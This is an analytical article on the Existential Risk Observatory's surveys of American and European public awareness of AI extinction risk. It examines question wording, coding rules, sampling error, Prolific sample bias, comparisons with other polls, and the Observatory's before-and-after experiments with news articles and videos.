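# The Existential Risk Observatory's Surveys of Public Awareness of AI Extinction Risk

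## The organisation and its open question

The Existential Risk Observatory is a small nonprofit in Amsterdam that tries to lower the risk of human extinction by informing public debate. Since December 2022 it has asked members of the public, most of them American, to name three events that could cause human extinction, and has counted how many name artificial intelligence. The share was 7% in the first American survey and 34% in August 2026. The Observatory treats it as a measure of public awareness of AI extinction risk, the possibility that AI causes the extinction of humanity. (Its own writings usually say "AI existential risk" or "xrisk".)

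Otto Barten, a physicist and sustainable energy engineer, set up the Observatory in May 2021 and directs it. He had earlier founded and sold a company in smart charging for electric cars. According to OECD's *Otto Barten* page, he started the Observatory after realising that existential risks were even more important than climate change. The founders paid for the work themselves at first, and in mid-2022 the team still amounted to about three full-time staff. The Observatory organises debates between AI researchers, journalists and politicians and does some policy research, but it mainly works to get articles into newspapers and magazines. TIME's *Otto Barten* page lists four opinion pieces, published between February 2023 and November 2024.

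### From awareness to regulation

The Existential Risk Observatory's mission statement is that "being aware of a problem is the first step towards solving it", as quoted by London Futurists, a discussion group, when it invited Barten to speak. The Observatory gave a longer argument in August 2021, in a post introducing itself to the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It wrote that most people do not know what an existential risk is or where the main ones come from, and that researchers understandably put their research ahead of explaining it. It argued that if more people knew, more of them would choose to work on the problem, funding would increase and new institutes would open. It also expected that governments and others who already knew of the risk would give it higher priority, and that a more diverse group of people working on it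 would produce a more robust response.

Regulation, which is not among those five gains, became the centre of the argument a year later. In *Please help us communicate AI xrisk. It could save the world*, Barten (2022) wrote that he expected AI of general human ability to end humanity by default, and that regulation before anyone builds it might prevent this. He thought the public would probably accept such regulation, despite the significant economic damage it could do, if they believed the alternative might be extinction. He estimated that roughly 50% or more of both elites and ordinary people would have to believe this "wholeheartedly", and thought a deal between the United States and China could then be enough. He also recognised that persuading them would be hard, because decades of science fiction had made the idea seem ridiculous, so people who took it seriously kept quiet, and most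 AI academics at the time dismissed it.

By November 2024 Barten was citing low awareness as a major reason why laws such as SB-1047 did not get through, asking, "Why solve a problem one does not see in the first place?" California's governor had vetoed SB-1047, a state bill on the safety of the largest AI models, that September.

The 2021 version of the argument requires only that a fair number of people hear of the problem, since a few of them will then work on it or fund that work. The 2022 version requires half the population to be convinced. A survey that counted people who had heard of AI extinction risk would measure what the 2021 version requires, but it would provide little evidence of whether people are convinced.

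In 2021, before it ran any surveys, the Observatory measured its progress by the number of articles in major Dutch news outlets that mentioned existential risk, which it aimed to raise by a quarter before the end of March 2022. In January 2022 it reported success, saying that Dutch national newspapers had printed seven articles on AI and existential risk in 2021 without its help and that it had added two, an increase of 29%. It used other people's figures to estimate the effect on readers. The two newspapers claimed 1.2 million readers between them, and research on opinion pieces suggested that 15 to 20% of readers change their view after reading one, with about half of the changes lasting. Multiplying these figures gives 90,000 to 120,000 lasting changes of mind, but that assumes every claimed reader of both papers read the piece, which is surely wrong.

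By early 2022 the Observatory had a theory in which everything depended on public awareness, but no figure for that awareness. It had also promised to research which ways of communicating work best. Asking people a survey question would give a baseline, and asking it again after they had read an article or watched a video would give a score for that item, the "conversion rate" that Barten later quoted to funders. The January 2022 post had also picked the United States as the first country to expand to, because of its research money, its AI laboratories and the global reach of its press, and most of the surveys have been American.

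### Wording and coding

The question begins "Please list three events, in order of probability (from most to least probable)", and specifies events "that you believe could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It does not mention AI. In the first two rounds, it came at the start of an experiment. The figure in the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* (2023) is the share of participants who named AI when first asked, before seeing any article or video.

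The respondents come from Prolific, an online platform that supplies paid survey participants who meet the researcher's criteria. For the American surveys, participants had to be adults who lived in the United States and spoke fluent English. People choose to join Prolific, so even a large sample of its members is not a random sample of the American public.

The Existential Risk Observatory described its coding rule in December 2025, when it questioned 300 people. It counts respondents as aware if they put AI or a similar term, such as "robots" or "computers", anywhere among their three answers, and as unaware otherwise. "Technology" does not count as a similar term. Three invented answer sheets show how the rule works.

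| Sheet | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Nuclear war | Climate change | Robots taking over | Aware |
| B | Technology we can't control | A new pandemic | Asteroid | Unaware |
| C | World war | All the computers failing | Famine | Aware |

Sheet A is easy to classify. The respondent ranks robots third, which counts towards the awareness figure just as a first place would. The Observatory does use the order of answers in its experiments, where it counts a participant who ranks AI higher after seeing a media item as a success.

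The respondent for sheet B may well have been thinking of AI, but a coder can't know that, since uncontrollable technology might equally mean engineered viruses. The rule therefore counts the sheet as unaware. Sheet C is miscoded in the other direction, at least if the coder applies the rule literally. Someone who fears that all the computers will fail is worried about power cuts and empty shops, which have little to do with AI extinction risk, but the sheet counts as aware because "computers" is on the list of accepted words.

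Answers like C are probably rare. The problem with B could be more serious for comparisons over time. The first survey took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when many people with a vague fear of clever machines may not have thought to use the word "AI". Someone with the same fear in 2026 would almost certainly write "AI". Some of the rise could therefore reflect a change in vocabulary. How much is unknown, though it would take a lot of such people to explain a rise from 7% to 34%.

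### Why the question has no list and asks for no percentage

Pollsters more often use a closed-list question, in which respondents choose from causes that the pollster supplies. The Observatory wanted to know how many people connect AI with human extinction unprompted, and someone who has never thought about the matter can pick AI from a list because it seems plausible. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2024) noted that 17% of respondents had picked AI or robots from a list in an earlier YouGov poll. When it put nearly the same open question as the Observatory's to British adults, 9% gave that answer.

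Another possible explanation for that gap is less comfortable for the Observatory. As Rethink Priorities suggested, some people may think of AI but leave it out because it looks silly, then select it when they see it on a pollster's list and realise it is an acceptable answer. This explanation applies Barten's own 2022 point about science fiction and ridicule to surveys. If he was right, unprompted awareness partly measures embarrassment, and it can rise when famous scientists talk about extinction risk on television, even if nobody learns anything new. A campaigner may still count that as progress, but it would be progress in people's willingness to mention the risk rather than in their awareness of it.

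The other alternative is to ask people for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The Observatory has done this too, but Barten came to trust the answers less. In a comment under the December 2025 post, he wrote that many people just give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they do not see the existential risk of AI at all. He added that the two methods usually showed similar trends.

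The Observatory's first study fits this description. Alexia Georgiadis wrote the paper, and her colleague Barten summarised it in *Paper Summary* (2023). Before seeing any media item, its 500 American and Dutch participants put the chance of extinction by AI within 100 years at 13.5% on average. According to Barten, more than 90% of those who answered the open question named nothing like AI among their three events. Suppose that exactly a tenth did name it, and that all of them put the chance at 100%. The other nine-tenths must still have averaged almost 4%. If the tenth averaged a more believable 50%, the rest averaged about 9%, which is oddly high for people who left AI off their lists of likely causes of human extinction.

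Barten thinks these people had no view until they had to give a number. That is plausible, and it is a good reason not to rely on percentages. But the same figures would appear if many respondents did see a risk from AI but thought three other things were more dangerous. This is the first of two objections readers have raised to the open question.

### What a place in the top three means

Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk and where Barten publishes the survey results, raised two objections. The first is that a person may know the case for AI extinction risk well and still consider other risks more likely. The second is that people who rank AI in their top three can hold very different views of how likely extinction is. For example, one respondent could give nuclear war a 20% chance of ending humanity this century, a pandemic 15%, climate change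 12% and AI 10%. She would list the first three, and the coder would mark her unaware. Another respondent could think the whole subject far-fetched and put every cause at one in a million, but list AI first because he saw a film about it last week. The coder would mark him aware.

Barten agreed with both points but doubted that either had a significant impact. He replied that people find human extinction extremely unlikely, "almost absurd", and very rarely have three other significant extinction concerns. If he is right, people who take the risk from AI seriously would nearly always have room for it on their list.

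The answers people give do not support Barten. In the British survey, climate change appeared on 58% of lists, nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on 42% and pandemics on 37%, and Rethink Priorities reports that respondents overwhelmingly filled all three places. A form with three spaces invites three answers, and many of them may be idle, so Barten could be right that few people have three serious worries. But that would not fix the measure, because an idle answer takes up a place just as a serious one does. His reply holds only if people who take AI seriously write it down before they run out of spaces. That is far from guaranteed for somebody who regards AI as a real but lesser danger, since nuclear war, climate change and pandemics come to mind so easily.

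Two other results suggest that the number of causes people can name affects how many name AI. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in April 2023 to choose the single most likely cause of extinction from a list, 4% chose AI and 42% nuclear war. In the same month, 12% of the Observatory's American respondents named AI when they could give three causes and had no list to choose from. The samples differ, but a list should have made people more likely to choose AI, so the extra answers are the most likely reason for the higher figure. Allowing a fourth answer would presumably raise it again. The British survey also found, to its authors' surprise, that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. They were also much less likely to name climate change, and Rethink Priorities cautiously suggested that this may have left them with an answer to spare. If so,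 the Observatory's figure could rise merely because memories of Covid fade and fewer people name pandemics.

The evidence is mixed on Barten's claim that most people find extinction almost absurd. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Barten could fairly answer that people will agree with a direct question, or give a percentage when asked for one, without much conviction, and the 6% tends to support him. But his claim strengthens the second objection. If most people find extinction almost absurd, then so do many of those who write "AI" on the form, and their answers are weak grounds for his conclusion, in the same December 2025 post, that an appreciable minority of the public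 "is concerned".

An earlier exchange shows how much the label "aware" differs from what the open question measures. Under the March 2023 summary, a reader argued that people already know about AI extinction risk in their own terms, as the idea that robots could become sentient and take over the world, but file it under science fiction. Barten pointed to the 90% and more who had named no such thing, and concluded that they either thought a robot takeover unlikely or expected it more than a century from now. Both are judgements about a danger the person has heard of. Somebody who has watched *The Terminator* and dismissed it is unaware by the coding rule, though hardly in the ordinary sense. The open question identifies people who think of AI among the first few causes of extinction and are willing to say so. They are a narrower group than those who have heard of the risk, and overlap only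 partly with those who believe in it wholeheartedly.

Barten calls the method rough because not every participant takes all the questions seriously and some answers are obviously self-inconsistent. He therefore did not consider the 24% of December 2025 very meaningful by itself, and the Existential Risk Observatory attached the same warning to the 34% of August 2026. The team does not say in either post whether it removed careless responses before counting, whereas Rethink Priorities excluded anyone who gave more than one nonsensical answer. Someone who types nonsense to collect the fee is unlikely to type "AI" by accident, so careless respondents probably lower the figure a little. If their share stays about the same from one survey to the next, they do not much distort the trend, which is the part of the result Barten asks readers to take seriously.

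## Public awareness from 2022 to 2026, and how far to trust the figures

The Observatory has published five figures for unprompted awareness in the United States, each higher than the last. The latest comes from its August 2026 post *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. Barten adds in the title that "the curve is steepening".

| Round | Named AI | Margin of error (points) | Change since previous round (points) | Range for the change (points) |
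| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 | +5 | 0.3 to 9.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 | +3 | −2.5 to 8.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 | +9 | 2.7 to 15.3 |
| August 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 | +10 | 2.8 to 17.2 |

The margins and ranges assume 300 respondents in every round. The August 2026 post and the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* both give that number, but it probably describes only the latest rounds. In its summary of the April 2023 study, the Existential Risk Observatory reported 350 participants, in seven groups of 50. It also gave the December 2022 share as about 6.9%, which matches 24 people out of 350 but no whole number of people out of 300 (20 would be 6.7% and 21 would be 7.0%). Using 350 respondents would lower the April 2023 margin only slightly, from 3.7 points to 3.4.

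The 2023 summary contains a more misleading slip, describing the rise from 6.9% to 12.3% as "a growth of 178 percent". The later figure is 178% of the earlier one, so the growth is 78%.

Elsey and Moss (2024), in the Rethink Priorities report *British public perception of existential risks*, quote an awareness figure of 11% for the Dutch participants in the Observatory's first study. The Observatory surveyed Americans, Dutch and British people for a report on trends in 2024. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, summarises the result as 15% in the United States and 19% in the Netherlands and the UK. If 19% is the figure for the Dutch alone, awareness was four points higher among the Dutch than among Americans in both studies.

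### Sampling error

A different 300 people, recruited on the same day, would have given a slightly different figure. Suppose that a share p of the population would name AI, and that n people chosen at random answer the question. About 95 samples in 100 will then give a figure within this distance of p:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For August 2026, p is 0.34 and n is 300. The fraction under the root is 0.00075, and its square root is 0.027. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 0.054, or 5.4 points, so the August figure is compatible with a true share between about 29% and 39%.

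The margin of error for a change between two rounds is wider than the margin for either round, because both figures are subject to sampling error. The formula is the same, except that the two values of p(1 − p)/n are added under the square root. For the rise from 24% to 34%, this gives a margin of 7.2 points, so the real rise was between 3 and 17 points. The rise from 12% to 15% could be entirely due to chance, and there may even have been a small fall. For the first rise, in the months after ChatGPT came out, the range only just excludes zero. Over the whole period the rise is 27 points, give or take 6, which sampling error could not plausibly produce.

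These margins are minimums. The formula is for random samples, and people volunteer for Prolific.

### Whether the curve is steepening

Barten is more careful in the text of the August post than in its title. He presents the faster rise "somewhat more speculatively" than the rise itself, says it may be comparable to the one after ChatGPT's launch, and admits there are too few data points to be sure.

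Awareness rose by 9 points in the 20 months from April 2024 to December 2025, or 0.45 points a month. It then rose by 10 points in about eight months, or 1.25 points a month. It rose at the same rate in the four months after December 2022, so Barten's comparison with the ChatGPT period is correct on the raw figures.

But the December 2025 figure ends the slow period and starts the fast one, so if that sample happened to come out low, the earlier rise looks too slow and the later one too fast. A true share of 28.6% instead of 24% would be just inside the margin of error, and would make the line from April 2024 to August 2026 straight. Allowing for error in all three rounds, the later rise was faster by 0.8 percentage points a month, give or take 1.1. An accelerating rise is therefore the better guess, but a steady rise since 2024 would also fit the data. Another round would help, especially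 with 1,000 people instead of 300.

### Explanations offered for the rise

To explain the first step, the Observatory pointed to the surge in media coverage that followed ChatGPT's release. At least 80% of participants in each April 2023 group knew the chatbot, but the Observatory did not report whether they were more likely to name AI than participants who didn't, which would have been a more useful test.

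Barten suggests, as a personal feeling, that the latest change came from the acceleration of AI capabilities and what he calls the "rogue AI summer", together with the media attention it received. The timing at least fits, since Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026, also refers to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" as the background to its questions.

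Nobody asked the respondents why AI came to mind, so both explanations are conjectures based on timing. British polling gives some support to the first. YouGov (2023) has repeatedly asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. The share choosing "robots/artificial intelligence" was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% about 15 months later. No other cause on the list gained in those 15 months. YouGov linked the rise to ChatGPT and to a public statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety and signed by senior figures in the field, that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The poll was taken after both events, so it can't separate the effect of using ChatGPT from the effect of hearing experts warn about AI.

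The YouGov poll also found Britons no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetime (9 to 11% did), even though AI had moved up the list of causes. If Americans reacted similarly, a good part of the rise in the Observatory's figures may reflect a change in what people associate with extinction far more than a change in how worried they are about it.

### A British survey with nearly the same question

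The survey by Elsey and Moss is the best independent check on the Observatory's method. Rethink Priorities had been asked to add the open question to its large regular poll, but open answers take too long to collect and code at that scale, so the two researchers ran a separate survey from 31 July to 2 August 2024. They asked people in Great Britain to name the three things "most likely to lead to" human extinction within a century.

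Elsey and Moss also recruited through Prolific, but took more precautions. Prolific applied quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers then gave more weight to answers from under-represented groups and less to those from over-represented groups, so that the sample matched the British adult population in age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote at the 2024 general election. A language model sorted the answers into categories and a person checked its work. As in the Observatory's coding, "technology" in general did not count as AI. Of the 1,496 people who began, the researchers removed only five for repeated nonsense or for not answering the open question, which suggests that outright gibberish is not much of a problem on Prolific. The final sample was 1,452.

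About as many respondents named AI (9%) as natural disasters (10%), and far more named asteroids or other cosmic events (25%). Elsey and Moss thought the 9% was roughly similar to the 7% and 11% that the Observatory had found in 2022. Barten also thought the results were fairly similar, and said this gave him confidence in both studies.

That is too generous if the comparison is with the Observatory's own British figure from the same year. PauseAI's summary puts that figure at 19%, more than twice as high. Even if the Observatory surveyed only 300 British people, sampling error would explain a gap of only about 5 points, not 10.

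Weighting does not seem to be the explanation. Elsey and Moss found no clear link between education and naming AI, so having too many graduates in a sample should make little difference. Reform UK voters tended to name AI most often, and a left-leaning sample has too few of them, so an unweighted British sample should, if anything, have produced a low figure.

Awareness is also unlikely to have halved within a few months. The Observatory's question asks for events that "could potentially" cause extinction, which invites far-fetched answers slightly more than "most likely" does. Something around the question may also have put AI in people's minds. Elsey and Moss did not tell participants what the survey was about until they had entered it. A Prolific listing with AI in its title would attract people interested in the subject and remind everyone else of it, though there is no evidence that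 the Observatory did this. Two teams asked almost the same question on the same platform, in the same country and year, and one figure was double the other. The 34% could therefore be wrong by a similar factor if used to estimate what Americans in general would write.

### Who answers on Prolific

In 2023, a reader of *Paper Summary* warned against drawing conclusions from Prolific data without weighting. The reader described Prolific's users as quite liberal and quite educated, and said that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. In the 2020 election, Biden won about 52% of the votes cast for the two men. The Observatory doesn't mention weighting in its posts on the 24% and 34% figures.

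The size of this error depends on how differently the two camps answer. If Biden voters make up 74% of a sample instead of 52%, they are overrepresented by 22 points, and the raw figure is off by 22% of the gap between the camps. If 38% of Biden voters and 23% of Trump voters name AI, the raw figure is 34% and the weighted one 31%. Weighting would lower 34% to 24% only if the gap were about 45 points, with practically no Trump voters naming AI. Political lean by itself is therefore a fairly modest problem for estimating the level of awareness.

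It isn't even clear that it pushes the figure up. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a weighted American poll with a list of causes, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose AI. That gap is within the margin of error for groups of that size, but it is in the same direction as the result for Reform voters. The explanation may also be the same, since 56% of Democrats chose climate change, against 12% of Republicans, which left more Republicans to choose another cause.

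The Sentience Institute, an American research group, put the same questions to a nationally representative sample and a Prolific sample for its *AIMS Survey 2024*. The Prolific users matched the census well on age and sex, but they were more educated, more liberal and had more experience with AI. They also perceived lower risks from it, according to *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*. People who use AI a lot may well think of it sooner when asked for three causes of extinction, but be less afraid of it than other people are. These effects shift the awareness figure in opposite directions, and nobody has measured which is stronger.

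The points above concern the measured level of awareness, not the trend. If the sample leans the same way in every round and this affects answers in the same way, it shifts each result by a similar amount and mostly leaves the trend unchanged. So does a coding rule that is somewhat too strict or too loose. The trend becomes misleading when something changes between rounds, such as the kind of people who join Prolific, the words they use for AI, or the way opinion divides along political lines.

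American liberals and conservatives have diverged in how much they worry about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By 2026 the figure had risen to 61% for liberals, while for conservatives it was 44%. A sample with 22 points too many liberals and 22 points too few conservatives would have put overall concern about 1 point too low in 2023 and about 4 points too high in 2026, overstating the rise by more than 4 points.

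If answers to the open question shifted in the same way, and Prolific's participants still have the same political lean, the rise since 2022 would shrink from 27 points to about 23, which changes little. The steepening would be affected more. If most of the shift among liberals happened in 2026, it could account for 4 of the last 10 points, and the other 6 would be within sampling error. The Observatory could check this worst case by publishing separate figures for liberals and conservatives.

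### Lists and direct questions

In Britain, 17% of people picked AI from YouGov's list of causes, while 9% of respondents named it unaided in Elsey and Moss's open survey. The gap is more striking because YouGov's respondents chose about two causes each, while nearly everyone in the open survey gave three. Most other causes therefore did better in the open survey. Climate change got 58% there and 38% from the list, and pandemics got 37% and 29%.

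Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations for this gap, unfamiliarity and embarrassment, but call both speculative. If either is right, the gap should close as the idea becomes familiar and respectable.

The American figures are at least consistent with that. In August 2025, 16% of YouGov's 1,128 respondents chose AI from the list, and four months later 24% of the Observatory's respondents named it without one. At the pace the Observatory had been recording, four months would add only about 2 points. The number of answers each person gave matters more. YouGov's American respondents also chose about two causes each, and if they had chosen three in the same proportions, roughly 23% would have chosen AI. The two polls would then agree, which would mean that a list no longer gave AI any advantage. But the British and American comparisons involve different countries as well as different years, and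 the Observatory's figures may simply be too high, as its British one seems to have been.

Polls that ask about AI directly find much higher levels of concern. The Quinnipiac University Poll found in September 2026 that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same month, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a similar result from another poll. YouGov has reported that 75% of Britons are concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

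Respondents to such questions are given the idea and only have to rate their concern, so it is easy to choose "somewhat concerned". In the Quinnipiac poll 38% were very concerned, which is close to the Observatory's 34%, though there is no reason to think that they are the same people. Many of those concerned may not have been thinking of a rogue AI. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The Observatory's coding doesn't separate these fears either, since a respondent who writes "AI" may be thinking of a dictator using armed drones.

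Small differences in wording also matter a great deal. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from earlier in 2026, reports that 41% of Americans are concerned that a technology "will cause" the end of the human race. That covers every technology, including AI, yet the figure is 32 points below Quinnipiac's for AI that "could potentially" threaten survival. The events of the summer may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. In the 2026 poll that Jain reported, only 27% of registered voters called extinction by AI likely. These polls differ by more than the whole rise in the Observatory's series, which has the advantage that its question has not changed since 2022.

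## The before-and-after experiments with articles, videos and interviews

The Observatory's first two surveys, in December 2022 and April 2023, were also experiments to see which of seventeen articles and videos led people to name AI as an extinction risk.

### Procedure and measures

Participants used an online form to answer the open question and give the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction within 100 years. They then read one article or watched one video and answered the same questions again. Each article or video had its own group of 50 people from Prolific. The experiments compared people's answers with their own earlier ones, but had no comparison group of people who answered both sets of questions without seeing anything about AI in between.

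The conversion rate is the share of participants who either add AI to their second list or rank it higher there than on their first. Everyone else counts as showing no effect, including those who drop AI from the list or move it down.

conversion rate = (people who add AI + people who move it up) / all participants

Someone who puts AI third before reading and second afterwards therefore counts as a success, although she already connected AI with extinction. Barten described the rate to funders as the share of readers who "newly connect" the two, a description that leaves out people like her.

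The stated extinction probability is the percentage that a participant gives. *Paper Summary* scores it similarly to the lists, counting any rise as a success, whether from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 60%, and any fall as no effect. However, the main published results for this measure are averages, which do reflect falls and the size of each change.

### The first study

Georgiadis tested ten items on 500 people. Three were videos: one showing Elon Musk's warnings, one by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and a CNN segment about a warning from the physicist Stephen Hawking. The other seven were articles, four in English from CNBC, Salon, Vox and the Washington Post, and three from the Dutch newspapers AD and Trouw.

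The conversion rate ranged from 26% (13 of 50 people) to 64% (32 of 50) and averaged 40%. Participants' average estimate of the probability of extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

Georgiadis also looked for differences between formats and between groups of people. *Paper Summary* reports a larger increase for videos than for articles, and puts the average at 4.8%. This must mean that videos raised the stated probability by 4.8 points more than articles did, because a total rise of 4.8 points for videos would be below the 6.8-point average for all items, even though videos did better than articles. On the same reading, the rise was 4.3 points larger for women than for men, and 3.0 points larger for people with a bachelor's degree than for people with other education levels.

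The result for education is the weakest of the three, because it was statistically significant only at the 5% level, while the other two were significant at the 1% level. Georgiadis also examined age, country and field of work, and with that many comparisons, one result at the 5% level is not surprising. The difference between videos and articles could reflect a difference between American and Dutch participants, because all three videos were in English, while three of the seven articles were in Dutch.

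### The second study

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items, all on Americans, and added a question asking how concerned people were on a scale from 0 to 10. The items included interviews with two well-known professors who wanted a pause in AI experiments, Stuart Russell on CNN and Gary Marcus on CNBC. They also included two TIME articles, one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for a complete shutdown of advanced AI development, and one by Barten and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

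| Item | Conversion rate | Rise in mean stated probability (points) | Rise in mean concern (0 to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Economist, on stopping AI "going rogue" | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, Russell | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Marcus | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| TIME, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| TIME, Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article, on an AI "godfather" | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
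| Fox News video, on the White House's response | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory attributed the differences to trust in the outlets. More than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and TIME, compared with 55% for Fox News among those who read its article and 62% among those who watched its video. This explanation fits the conversion rates and concern scores, but not the stated probabilities, where the Fox video did about as well as The Economist and Barten's article in TIME tied for last with the Fox article. The Observatory noted both exceptions.

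The Observatory also noticed that the median stated probability, the answer of the person in the middle, rose least for CNN, the two Fox items and Barten's article. For CNN and the Fox video, this suggests that much of the rise in the mean came from a few people who changed their answers a lot. The Observatory suggested that these might be the people who trusted the channel. It could have checked this by comparing participants who trusted Fox with those who didn't.

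A reader of the first study's summary had suspected that longer items worked better. The Observatory tested this on the fourteen items it had shown to Americans over the two studies, and found a positive correlation between length and conversion rate for articles and a small one for videos. Conversion rate also correlated positively with trust in the outlet. But each graph had only a few points, because the items were split between two formats, and there were large exceptions. The Washington Post article was about as long as the Salon article but converted far fewer people. The first CNN video had a much higher conversion rate than its length or trust in CNN would predict. The Observatory said it needed more data to be sure of any of these relationships.

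### Effects that do not come from the media item

Participants answer the open question for the second time just after an article or video about the dangers of AI. Someone who adds AI to the list may have changed her mind, but she may also just remember what she has read or watched, or want to give the answer the researchers seem to want. But on average, 60% of participants in the first study neither added AI nor moved it up, so most people evidently did not feel obliged to repeat the message.

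The form itself also prompts participants to think about AI, because it asks them to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction before they see the media item. A few would probably add AI to their second list even after reading an article on an unrelated topic, such as gardening. The Observatory could have measured this effect by giving 50 people an unrelated article.

Another problem is that the conversion rate counts only upward changes. Suppose that 17 people in a group of 50 name AI before reading an article. That is 34%, the share in August 2026. The article has no effect, and 17 people name AI afterwards. But answers to open questions vary, so 8 of the original 17 leave AI out the second time and 8 other people add it. The conversion rate is then 8 out of 50, or 16%, although awareness has not changed. If people's second lists were unrelated to their first, 22% of participants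 would add AI by chance (34% of the 66% who had not named it).

This problem was fairly small in the two published studies. Fewer than one in ten participants named AI at the start of the first study, and only they could drop it or move it up the list. Even if all of them had done one or the other, the share naming AI would still have risen by about 30 points. The April 2023 share of 12% leaves slightly more room for error. The problem grows as more people become aware of the risk, so, other things being equal, chance additions would make an article look more effective today than in 2022. But a higher starting share also has the opposite effect, because people who already put AI first can't count as successes. Conversion rates from different years are therefore not comparable.

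In March 2023 Vasco Grilo, a reader of *Paper Summary*, objected to the same rule for the stated probability. He said that calling a fall "no effect" was incomplete and that a tiny rise should not count as much as a very large one. He proposed subtracting the mean before from the mean after. Barten replied that the full paper did discuss these mean changes and that the methodology section should have made this clearer. That is a good answer for the stated probability, since the rise from 13.5% to 20.3% is the figure Grilo wanted. But it does not address the same fault in the conversion rate, which the Observatory used to rank the items. The Observatory could similarly correct that rate by subtracting the people who drop AI or move it down.

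The research group AI Impacts asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or something close to it, showed each of them one of eleven arguments (one of them a control), and asked again. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the first of four polls, participants were much more likely to lower their estimate than to raise it. Under the Observatory's scoring rule, everyone who lowered their estimate would count as showing no effect, and the few who raised it would give the arguments a positive score. AI Impacts describes the poll as "small and scrappy" and the results as very confusing, so it is weak evidence about how people respond to arguments, but it is enough to show that researchers should count movement in both directions.

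### Ranking the items

With 50 people per item, the margin of error is about 14 points for a conversion rate of 52% and almost 20 points for the difference between two items. The Economist's lead over CNN, CNBC and Yudkowsky's article was two people, or 4 points, which is well within that margin.

The conversion rates of the seven items in the April 2023 study varied hardly more than they would by chance. If all seven had the same true rate, the gap between the best and worst results would typically be about 19 points, and the actual gap was 22. The two Fox items together converted about 30% of 100 people, and the four best items together converted 49% of 200, a gap of 19 points with a margin of error of 11. The Fox items therefore probably did worse, though choosing the groups after seeing the results makes this look more certain than it is. In the first study, the gap between best and worst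 was 38 points, when chance would typically produce about 21, so those ten items almost certainly differed in effect.

The differences are harder to explain because the items vary in outlet, speaker, message and length. The Fox video was about the White House's response to concerns about AI, while Yudkowsky argued for a shutdown, so the video might have done just as badly on CNN. Barten's and Yudkowsky's articles both appeared in TIME, so trust in the magazine cannot explain why the stated probability rose by 4 points after Barten's and 11 after Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's more drastic message may be the reason, but with groups of this size the 7-point gap could also be chance.

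Two readers of *Paper Summary* offered different explanations for why the CNN segment in the first study worked so well, but neither could test his theory with only one segment of this kind. Geoffrey Miller thought it had worked especially well because people see Hawking as a genius and not as a politically divisive figure. Jakub Kraus replied that the CNBC article was also mostly about Hawking, but its effect was unremarkable. He added that most of the CNN segment was an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, and suggested that Barrat's smooth delivery might explain its success.

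*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment Johanna ran for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles, with a fearful, hopeful or mixed tone. The fearful article raised people's assessment of the risk most, with 9% of its readers rating it "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Barten praised the work but asked whether, with only one article per emotion, some other property of the articles could have caused the difference. The same question applies to his own comparison of outlets, which has one or two items from each. Johanna also had a control group, so she could at least show that reading an article made a difference.

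### Experiments with a control group

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this subject. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British, through Prolific for three experiments. They published their hypotheses in advance. One group saw five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite all the headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that outlet and style would not vary with the message.

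Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. On a scale from 1 to 5, the headlines about existential risk raised the rating for existential outcomes by 0.28 points in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi also used a scale from 1 to 10 in the third experiment. The rating on that scale rose by 0.31 points, but the rise was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of tests.

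These rises are 3% to 7% of the length of the scale. The average rise in stated probability in the Observatory's first study was similar, at 6.8 points out of 100. The comparison is loose, because five headlines are much less material than a whole article and the questions were different. But the control group rules out chance changes and hints in the questionnaire as explanations for the rise. It is therefore reasonable to believe that media items about AI extinction risk make people rate the risk higher, at least for a short time. The experiments do not similarly support a conversion rate of 40%, because they had no open question.

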